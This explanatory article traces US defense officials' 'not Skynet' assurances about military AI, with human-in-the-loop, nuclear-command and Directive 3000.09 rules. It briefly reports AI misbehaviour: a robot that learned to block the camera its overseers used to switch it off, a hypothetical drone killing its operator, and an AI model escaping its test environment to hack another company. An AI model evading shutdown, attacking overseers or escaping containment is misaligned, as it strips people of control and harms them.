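# Pentagon Officials' Assurances That the US Military Is Not Building Skynet

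## What officials said about Skynet and the Terminator

Since 2010, senior US defense officials have often mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, when explaining the military's work on artificial intelligence. Mostly to reassure people, they said that the Pentagon wants machines that help soldiers and that a person will keep the decision to kill. "We are not building Skynet" is a fair summary of many of these remarks, but the officials' wording varied, and some statements were much less firm. Gen. Paul Selva brought up the Terminator to argue that the worry deserved a public debate. Below, "the assurance" means any official statement that US military AI is not, or will not become, Skynet or the Terminator.

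### Skynet and the basic terms

In the films, Skynet is an American military network that takes over the country's strategic defense from human decision-makers. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) retells the plot. The network goes online on August 4, 1997, learns rapidly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. Seeing humanity as a threat, it attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die. It also sends Terminators, cyborgs that look like people, back in time to assassinate resistance fighters. Officials often conflate Skynet and the Terminator, although the names stand for somewhat different fears. Skynet stands for a network that takes over command of a war, and the Terminator for a single machine that hunts people on its own.

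Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. People who debate such weapons also distinguish between a human "in the loop," who must approve a strike before the machine can carry it out, and a human "on the loop," who watches a machine that can act by itself and can stop it.

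Narrow AI is software for set tasks, such as picking out trucks in drone video. General AI would have broad abilities, and former deputy defense secretary Robert Work distinguished it from narrow AI in 2018 by saying it would set its own goals. Skynet is general AI with no human approving or overseeing its actions. Nearly everything the officials were defending was narrow AI.

In most of the cases below, the official brought up the film. The clear exception is Gen. Mike Holmes, whom a reporter asked about Skynet by name.

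### 2010 to 2016: Robert Work and Paul Selva

The earliest of these remarks was a joke Work made on October 5, 2010, when he was under secretary of the Navy and was taking questions at the Expeditionary Warfare Conference. According to Standifer (2010) in *Future Think*, Work responded to one question by saying, "The question was: When does Skynet take over?" Standifer does not quote the original question, so the mention of Skynet may have been Work's paraphrase of a more serious one.

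Work then gave a serious answer, which was not a denial. He expected more and more of the military's battle networks to become automated. He thought the change would be gradual and called it a competition "that we don't want to lose". He guessed that by 2020 the services could buy a computer with about the capacity of a human brain. He offered reassurance only when someone asked whether the Rebel Alliance's success against the Empire in *Star Wars* gave him any doubts about this path. Work replied that there would be more unmanned and automated systems, but "we never ever ever want to lose the human element".

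Selva was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, when he spoke at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on January 21, 2016. The transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), shows that the moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, had asked about unmanned submarines and trucks, and that nobody had mentioned a film. Selva answered that the military could already build autonomous vehicles for land, sea and air, and that the country would have to decide whether it was willing to let them attack an enemy. He said this had implications for ethics and the laws of war, and others that he called the "terminator conundrum". He asked what happens when "that thing can inflict mortal harm" and has an intelligence of its own, and how anyone would know what was in its mind, if it had one, or be certain of what it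 was going to do.

O'Hanlon asked whether Selva was calling for a national debate, and Selva more or less said yes. He said the United States had not yet built AI that would decide to inflict harm, and that whether humans wanted to cross that line was "a debate we need to have, I would argue nationally and internationally".

O'Hanlon then pressed Selva on the line itself, which some weapons already seemed to blur. A sea mine detonates when it detects a certain acoustic signature, and designers had proposed submunitions that would loiter over a battlefield until they recognized a tank. No person orders the individual attack. Selva called such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent" because engineers write the signature into the code and test the weapon until they know precisely what it will do. An intelligent weapon would be one he could tell to learn the signature for itself. Selva was willing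 to let a machine learn a signature and use it to identify a target, but a human would then have to decide whether to attack. "That's about how far as I'm willing to go at this point," he said, limiting the statement to his position in 2016.

The Pentagon's own news service understood the talk the same way. Its report, Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, opens with the need for the public, at home and abroad, to understand what was coming, and its headline is a call for dialogue about new technologies.

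Work, by now deputy secretary of defense, spoke that May at a conference of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. He was promoting the "Third Offset", a plan to use AI and autonomy to make up for the numbers and growing sophistication of Russian and Chinese forces. He said that people who heard him on this subject immediately thought of Skynet and the Terminator. "I think more in terms of Iron Man," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator*. Iron Man is a comic-book and film hero who runs his powered suit with the help of a program called JARVIS. Work wanted machines that make a person more capable while "the human is still in control in all matters", not "killer robots that roam the battlefield" without human control.

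Work also recommended a good deal of other science fiction, including Keith Laumer's Bolo stories, whose heroes are gigantic, artificially intelligent tanks. He admired how loyally the tanks serve with human officers. The Bolos are an odd example for someone distancing himself from the Terminator, because they are thinking weapons, although on the right side, while JARVIS assists a man in a suit. Work added that the best commander would not be one who listens to the machine all the time.

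Selva returned to the subject on August 25, 2016, in a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with Kathleen Hicks, who later became deputy secretary of defense. Garamone (2016), again writing for the Pentagon's news service, quotes Selva's firmest statement, that building tools that absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence was "a fairly bright line that we are not willing to cross". Selva wanted to examine how law and convention could constrain everyone, but he expected that even then "there will be violators", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’*. He also argued that until countries agree on the limits, they have no baseline for telling whether someone is on the way to building "something like a Terminator".

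Selva gave his ten-year estimate in the same hour. Asked about such capabilities, he said, according to the Washington Free Beacon, that he meant an entirely robotic system that does not depend on a human decision even at the moment of attack, and that "we're told by the technologists" it was "a decade or so away". The opening lines of the Mulrine Grobe (2016) article *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously* leave out the technologists and present their forecast as Selva's own. They also attribute to him the claim that the idea behind the films "isn't too far-fetched". Garamone's report from the week before opens with nearly the same phrase in the reporter's own words, and none of the remarks it quotes contains the phrase.

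Selva said at the same event that a completely robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary "is here", though "not terribly refined" and "not terribly good". Scharre quoted that line on a slide for a defense audience in *The Terminator Dilemma*. Since Selva also mentioned technologists' estimate that the capability was ten years off, he presumably meant that a crude version existed and a usable one was a decade away. Counted from the day he mentioned it, that decade ended in August 2026.

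The closest statement to "we are not building Skynet" came from Work that same year at ASC16, an Air Force Association conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he assured the crowd the Pentagon "isn't seeking to create" Skynet, and that the whole effort was meant to speed up and strengthen human control of forces rather than replace it. This wording is the magazine's paraphrase, which puts only the word "Skynet" in quotation marks.

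Work's best-known assurance appeared in the New York Times on October 25, 2016, in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Rosenberg and Markoff, 2016). The two reporters had watched the military test a small unarmed drone on Cape Cod. With no one steering it, the drone searched a mock village for men with replica rifles and found them, although at one point it had trouble distinguishing a minaret from an armed man. The reporters wrote that the military was no longer debating whether to build autonomous weapons, only how much independence to give them. Work told them in an interview that there was "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet", but "That's not the way we envision it at all." He repeated the Iron Man comparison and said "there will always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. The article does not include the reporters' questions, so it is unclear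 who mentioned Skynet first.

This article is probably also the reason why people sometimes credit Work with the phrase "Terminator conundrum". The phrase is Selva's, from Brookings nine months earlier. Rosenberg and Markoff quote both men, but they write only that the quandary goes by that name inside the Pentagon, and they do not say who named it. The online headline then put the phrase on top of a story in which Work does most of the talking. It got worse in excerpts. The robotics site Robohub reposted a few lines of The New York Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016) on the day it came out, and there the headline stands directly above Work's remarks, with Selva gone altogether. (The print edition had a different headline, without the phrase.)

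Readers who attribute the phrase "Terminator conundrum" to Work instead of Selva will mistake it for part of a dismissal. Work mentioned the films to tell people that their fear was misplaced. Selva said the fear reflected a real problem that the Pentagon should not settle alone, though he also promised that the United States would not build what people feared.

### 2018 and 2019: Mike Holmes and Jack Shanahan

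Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017, used AI to analyze drone video because the Air Force did not have enough people to watch it all. Google, a subcontractor, had just announced that it would not continue with Maven beyond its existing contract when Gen. Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, met reporters at a Defense Writers Group breakfast in June 2018. Holmes compared training the software to a three-year-old learning to pick out the green things on an iPad. A reporter from the military news site Task & Purpose then asked him whether Maven was the first step toward Skynet.

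"I certainly hope not," Holmes replied.

Task & Purpose ran the story as *This Is Not How 'Skynet' Begins, Air Force Says*, and in its first sentence Holmes assures reporters that the answer is no. He had actually expressed a hope, because machines that had beaten experts at chess and Go were still far less effective without experienced human operators. Later he said he was "not worried yet" about another project, the air operations planning software AOC Pathfinder, taking over as Skynet. The "yet" may have been only a joke. But someone who read just the headline would see a flat official denial that Holmes never quite gave. Headlines can also distort in the other direction. In 2016, Mulrine Grobe's headline described the Pentagon as worrying "seriously" about the Terminator coming true and gave no indication that Selva had ruled out building one.

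Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan knew Maven better than Holmes did, having run it for two years before he became director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's new AI office. On March 12, 2019, he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His prepared statement, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), does not mention Skynet, but he brought it up when Senator Gary Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. Based on his work on Maven, he answered, "the algorithms fielded are light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems", according to the official transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-502*).

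Shanahan's statement was about the software that Maven had put into use by early 2019, which he described a moment later as brittle. He was not making a forecast or describing everything in the Pentagon's laboratories. He immediately added, however, that the department knew it had to start thinking about the policy implications. He also told Peters that people seemed to regard an autonomous weapon with general AI as the worst case, whereas he thought in terms of narrow AI.

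Shanahan was blunter in September 2019, at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University, where he also ruled out AI for nuclear command and control. "The hype is a little dangerous," he said, because most of it was uninformed, and some of it was a "Hollywood-driven killer robots/Terminator/SkyNet worst case scenario". He did not see that scenario "any time in my immediate future". This is the most dismissive of all the statements, but it covers only the immediate future. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, which reported the talk, quotes no question that might have prompted the remark. Shanahan also said that the military would certainly use AI in its weapons, to gain a competitive edge. Three years earlier, Work had promised that a man would always be in the loop. By the time of Shanahan's talk, Breaking Defense noted, the Pentagon's standard phrase had shifted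 from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", partly because some domains, such as cyber, demand responses too fast to wait for a person.

### 2023 to 2026

In recent years, mentions of the films have tended to come from outside the Pentagon. In May 2023, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations told a London audience about a simulated drone that killed its own operator because the operator kept calling off its strikes. He later said this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. Stratton and Kehrt describe the public filling social media with references to Skynet.

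When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another AI company, people began calling the date "Skynet Day". That week, Kellman and Bahr wrote for the Associated Press that US officials sometimes use *Terminator* language to frame the ethics of military AI. They quoted one official, Selva, in a statement from 2016.

Officials have kept making the promise after the film references stopped. In June 2026, after the US military had used AI heavily in its strikes on Iran, Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reported that military leaders had repeatedly tried to assure troops and the public that AI would not replace humans in making the final decision on a strike. The commanders it quotes by name had all retired, and none of them mentions Skynet.

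Serving officials have emphasized other concerns. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told SpaceX employees in January 2026 that he would reject any AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to KBSI's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*. His remark was a complaint about AI that refuses too much, not an assurance about Skynet.

In November 2026 the Pentagon gave the office that had absorbed JAIC a new name, the Super Intelligence Office. Its mission and existing programs stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The new name is part of the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), some experts say the new term is more aspirational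 than accurate.

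## What the assurances promise and what they leave open

The officials' remarks contain four assurances, and someone who hears one can easily think they have heard all four. The first three are that the Pentagon will not build weapons with general AI, that a human will make any decision to kill, and that AI will stay out of nuclear command. The fourth, that the Pentagon has no plans to change any of this for now, is more of a qualification than a promise, and officials attached it to most of the others.

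### No general AI

In October 2018, after he had left the Pentagon, Work gave his clearest explanation of what he was denying. "We are not talking about Skynets and we're not talking about Terminators," he told a technology conference, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Doesn’t Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says*. Those would be weapons with general AI, which "sets its own goals and can change them". He said nobody in the department was arguing for that. The department wanted narrow systems that receive a task from a person, work out several ways to accomplish it and choose one.

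He gave the example of a smart missile with preset parameters for choosing a target. It finds an enemy tank formation, identifies the command tank and picks the most lethal way to attack it. Work approved of this, calling it "a totally autonomous weapon" that "will do what it's asked to do". He said it would not wake up one morning and decide to shoot down an airplane.

An attack like this involves at least three choices: what the goal is, which target to hit and how to hit it. In Work's example people make the first choice and the missile makes the other two. Skynet, on his definition, would make all three. He could therefore deny Skynet and praise the missile in one speech without contradicting himself. The missile even appears to meet the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon system, because no operator intervenes after launch. (If an operator had picked out the formation beforehand,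 the missile might count as semi-autonomous, but Work's missile finds the formation by itself.)

The assurances rule out a machine that chooses its own war aims, but they allow one that hunts for targets on its own if someone gave it the mission. The Terminator is a borderline case under this standard because it carries out a mission that Skynet assigned.

A machine that does what it is asked can still cause trouble. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, gave an example at a 2017 AI conference where Work also spoke. Engineers had programmed a prototype warehouse robot, which was narrow AI, to put boxes down a chute, and a camera monitored it so that people could turn it off at the right time. The robot never gave itself a new goal, but it learned to block the camera and kept going, according to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*.

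Work himself also said at that conference that nobody had yet run enough narrow AI systems together in a network to see how they would interact. He partly trusted the Pentagon's slow, cautious testing, which is meant to show that a machine does exactly what people expect every time. But Skynet is a network, and testing one missile will reveal little about how a hundred different systems behave together.

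Since Work's speech, Congress has also set up a committee of senior defense officials to plan for advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence, under section 1535 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Lawfare reported. The act doesn't define the term, but an earlier version defined it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Work had instead defined general AI by who sets its goals, so his promise would not exclude a system that was this capable but still followed orders.

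Current policy follows Work's test more than the drafters'. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs security agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It sets no ceiling on how capable the models may be, but it requires that they be steerable, meaning that people can shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues the objectives they give it.

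### A human decides to kill

While still in office, Work had promised something stronger. "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit," he said at the 2017 conference. In his example, the people launching a weapon would give it five targets in order of priority. If the weapon could not find them, it would dive into the ocean or destroy itself instead of picking another target. People would make the decision at launch, so no one would have to pull the trigger at the moment of attack.

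This is hard to reconcile with the missile Work praised a year later. Picking the command tank out of a formation looks like deciding what target to hit. Work might have replied that "the command tank" was on the list and the missile only had to locate it. But once a description can replace a list, how much the missile decides depends on how broad the description may be, and it could be as broad as "any armored vehicle in this valley."

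Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, had asked about nearly the same case in August 2016. He said US policy required meaningful human control over lethal systems, but that this was not easy to define. He imagined a missile that uses its seeker to search a few hundred square meters, picks out the armored vehicle and attacks it autonomously. "Is that meaningful human control or not?" he asked, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). *Ground Robotics*, a slide deck Scharre presented to a defense audience, quotes both Selva and Kendall. In it, Scharre said the decisions ahead were about how much freedom to give a loitering munition that has lost contact with its operators, and how precisely a commander must specify the targets in advance, rather than whether to build "Terminators".

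Selva's rule instead depended on how the weapon comes to recognize a target. At Brookings, he said that a mine with a hard-coded signature may attack unsupervised, but a weapon that has learned its signature needs a person's approval. He allowed the simpler weapon more freedom because it is more predictable. "The signatures are known, thus, consequences are known," he said of hard-coded weapons. Engineers can read a rule they wrote, but it is very hard to tell how a learning machine learned something or why it made a certain decision, as Breaking Defense noted in its report on the 2017 conference.

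Under Selva's rule, Work's missile could attack unsupervised, like the mine, if engineers had written down exactly what distinguishes a command tank. If it had learned the difference from thousands of images, Selva would have wanted a person to approve the shot. Most of the progress in image recognition has come from machine learning, so his rule, taken literally, would require human approval for many modern weapons.

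His rule also has a weakness, because recognizing a target's signature doesn't establish what will happen if the weapon attacks it. A mine can recognize the sound of a ship's engine but not who is on board. Gen. David Perkins, who ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, made a similar point about artillery after hearing Kendall speak. Once a round has left the tube, "it's autonomous", and if a school bus drives in front of it he can do nothing. Perkins meant this to be reassuring, because the Army already had a lengthy process for deciding when to fire and he thought it could apply the same process to weapons with far more autonomy. That seems plausible for a weapon that lands soon after launch, but less so for one that searches for hours while the civilians it was supposed to avoid move around.

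In 2019, Breaking Defense reported a change of phrase from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", which loosens the promise further. With a human on the loop, a strike no longer needs an operator's approval and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The same article said the final decision to use lethal force would always remain in human hands, which is consistent with the new phrase only if failing to stop a strike counts as deciding on it.

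Militaries had accepted this arrangement for some purposes. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons, such as the Patriot air defense system, that can fire by themselves while people supervise. But he noted that their use is limited to defending bases and ships, that they target vehicles or missiles rather than people, and that their supervisors are on the spot. An operator watching many drones over a distant battlefield would have much less chance to intervene.

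Some experts now put more weight on accountability than on who makes the decision. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden administration's policies on military AI, argues that keeping humans responsible and accountable is the right approach in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen. He welcomed the memo's emphasis on the chain of command but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out. Accountability is worth having, but it is a different promise from human approval, because a commander can answer for a strike that no person individually approved.

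### No AI in nuclear command

The nuclear promise addresses the plot of the *Terminator* films more directly than the others do, because the disaster in the films begins when the military gives a computer network control of strategic defense. Shanahan made this promise at Georgetown in September 2019. He said nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, but "there is one area where I pause". He had read an article arguing that America needed a "Dead Hand", like the Soviet system designed to order a nuclear launch automatically if the leadership was dead. He said of the proposal, "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" His AI office had no part in the multibillion-dollar modernization of nuclear command and communications.

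One of Shanahan's two reasons was that using nuclear weapons is "the ultimate human decision", which will be as true in 2040 as it was in 2019. The other was "the immaturity of technology today", a reason that gets weaker as the technology improves.

This promise also covers a danger that the ban on general AI does not, because a machine can launch a missile without general intelligence. Jacob Vogelstein, a venture capitalist who spoke at the 2017 conference, thought a badly coded automated launch system was much more likely to kill everyone than an intelligent system plotting to take over the world.

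The written rules have changed several times since Shanahan spoke. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework alongside its National Security Memorandum 25. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), the framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Agencies could seek waivers from some parts of the framework, but not from this rule. The word "informing" extends the rule to the minutes before any order, when a president is trying to find out whether an attack is under way. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, renewed their commitment to keeping a human in the loop.

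Congress put a softer version into the defense act for fiscal year 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "requiring positive human actions" to execute a president's decision on nuclear weapons. But that requirement applies only to carrying out the order. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI in early warning networks, strategic communications and planning, as long as the government took particular care. Selva had expected a similar use in 2016, when he said that command networks would need AI so that they could react to outside attackers themselves. An AI that wrongly warned of incoming missiles could therefore mislead a president into ordering a launch, and humans could carry out that order while meeting the requirement for "positive human actions".

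Trump's June 2026 memo rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably included the framework, in which case its nuclear ban was rescinded too. The new memo's public text never mentions nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, which might restore the ban, but the public cannot check. Shanahan told Breaking Defense, in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, that he did not regard the memo as a whole as "a dramatic break", though he was discussing testing and control in general.

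A presidential memo cannot repeal a statute, so section 1638 still stands. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a firmer rule, and in June it approved a defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include AI safeguards in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use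 of AI*.

### Not now

Officials often limit their assurances to the present. Selva qualified his with "at this point". When Work said in 2017 that the Pentagon did not want weapons with general AI making the decision to kill, he added "at this time".

Work had already explained what could change the Pentagon's position. In March 2016 he said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then "have to make decisions on how we best can compete". The news agency AFP reflected this possibility in its headline, *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016). That May, the same month he compared the Pentagon's plans to Iron Man, Work asked how the country would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

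Kendall pressed the point in August, describing an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a human to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said. He argued that others would do it and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't". He reasoned that taking care to spare civilians takes time, so an enemy who cares less about them can act sooner. Work believed that humans working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall said Work might be right, but he did not know "how long it will be true".

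A Pentagon spokesman soon clarified that Kendall had never suggested the department should or would change its policies. That clarification is fair, since Kendall was describing the possible disadvantages of the restraint. Army Undersecretary Patrick Murphy answered him on moral grounds, saying that enemies might not share American values about protecting civilians, but "that's not something we're going to compromise".

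Murphy's reason for keeping humans in charge holds whatever the enemy does. So does Selva's "bright line", which he said the Pentagon owed it to the public to maintain, even though new technology might bring the military "dangerously close" to it. Work's reason was largely a prediction that human-machine teams would win, and in 2017 he admitted that there was no guarantee of this. If the prediction is wrong, much of his argument for restraint fails. Even if he was sincere, he was telling people only what the Pentagon intended at the time.

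The law does not make the promise any more permanent. According to Scharre, the laws of war do not require a human to make the decision, as long as the attack itself meets the legal tests. This became important in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

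Trump's memo also suggests that the White House thinks the situation Work worried about has arrived. It says competitors have been employing autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Trump responded by speeding up the adoption of AI and ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its job is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. That would not necessarily break any of the promises, because many unmanned aircraft are flown by remote pilots. But the mission statement Vincent quotes does not say who decides to fire.

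## What the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires

Directive 3000.09 is older than nearly all of the assurances. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed it on November 21, 2012, according to Breaking Defense (2023), so it was already in force when Selva and Work made their best-known remarks. Kathleen Hicks, whose 2016 conversation with Selva produced his "bright line", approved the current version as deputy secretary, and it took effect on January 25, 2023. The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, but Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Breaking Defense reported that he told reporters the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

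The 2012 guidelines were meant to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. These are attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to target. The directive is therefore mostly about accidents. Its rules are meant to make a weapon do what its commanders want, and they put few limits on what commanders may order it to do. The 2023 version adds that minimizing failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

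### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself, even if a supervising human can override it. The 2012 definition used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator", but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

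A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. It may still, on its own, track and identify potential targets, control when it fires, rank the selected targets and home in on them.

The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon, so it does not cover Selva's example of a mine that recognizes a ship's sound. It is less clear whether the directive covers targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the definition as covering drones and munitions, although the software that assigns targets to those drones may be making the more important choice. The paper proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without a person. Under the usual reading, the directive applies more clearly to a weapon like the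 Terminator than to Skynet, a network that commands other weapons.

### Human judgment and testing

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is reasonable up to a point, since a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while a crew planning a strike may have hours. But the vagueness also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon has failed the test, which is one reason many critics prefer "meaningful human control".

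The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Work promised "a man in the loop" in 2016, although the policy already set out how to get approval for weapons without one. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such statement. The official may have meant only that a person decides to use the weapon, but that is true of nearly every weapon.

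The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in 2023. It has no rule against general AI and no separate rule for nuclear weapons. Its closest provisions to Work's promise about general AI come from the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles, which the new version incorporates. These principles require that AI have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that people be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. A machine that set its own goals would probably not meet the first requirement.

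The testing rules are more concrete and also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior its designers did not foresee. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Crews must have controls they can readily understand. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work.

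The limit on time and area only partly deals with the problem of a weapon that searches for hours while civilians move around below it, because the commander sets the limit and may choose a large area and a long search. The rules also apply to each weapon system separately. Testing for emergent behavior might reveal some of the interactions between different systems that worried Work in 2017, but the directive does not require anyone to test a whole network of systems together.

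### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need two approvals, each from three senior officials. The first review comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Selva's old job) check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

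The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. Plans are enough for the first review, but by the second, tests must have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the weapon as built and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. A substantial later change to its algorithms, missions or targets can send it back through both reviews.

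Formal development of a weapon starts fairly late, which for a large program means at "Milestone B", after the early technology work. Horowitz stressed that the directive "does not, does not, cover" science and technology. Laboratories can therefore build and test experimental autonomous weapons before anyone has to ask for approval.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

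- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The 2023 version added the third exemption. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work" in it. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could open fire, and it would not have needed senior approval because tanks are equipment, even though they usually have people inside. The 2023 version also widened the second exemption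 to cover defensive weapons that are not at the base they protect. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network failed, such a weapon could still fire with no supervisor present.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The waiver removes the two approvals, so the three officials no longer have to confirm that the weapon leaves enough room for human judgment. The testing rules and the requirement for appropriate human judgment still apply, and the Pentagon's operational testing office still has to evaluate the weapons it oversees.

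### Work's missile under the directive

The missile that Work praised in 2018 finds an enemy tank formation, identifies the command tank and attacks it. Whether the Pentagon would have to review the missile depends on what happens before launch.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a column of tanks, and an operator chooses that column as the target for a missile. The directive's glossary lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, and a semi-autonomous weapon may rank the targets within such a group. So the missile can pick out the command tank on its own and still count as semi-autonomous. It needs no senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode.

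If nobody has seen any tanks, and the operator sends the missile over a valley to look for a formation and hit its command tank, the missile selects the group, so it is autonomous. None of the exemptions fits a lethal weapon sent out to attack, so the three officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding. They would have to do so even if the operator could watch the missile and call it off, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. Restricting the missile to one model of tank would not change this either, because the glossary's definition of a target group excludes "a specific type of target".

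The same missile, with the same seeker and software, could fall into either case, depending on whether a person had chosen those particular tanks. As Work describes it, the missile finds the formation by itself, which puts it in the second case, and the Pentagon could build it if the officials approved. Work had said a year earlier that the Pentagon would not design weapons that decide what target to hit, but the directive allows them.

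The directive does not distinguish, as Selva does, between a signature that engineers write and one that a machine learns. A missile that has learned to recognize command tanks from images needs extra tests of its AI, but it falls into the same category as one that follows hand-written rules.

The categories also depend on intention. A weapon meant to work in both modes needs the review, but one that could work autonomously without being meant to may not. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the military would be using a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without approval, but the weapon could still operate that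 way if they broke the rule.

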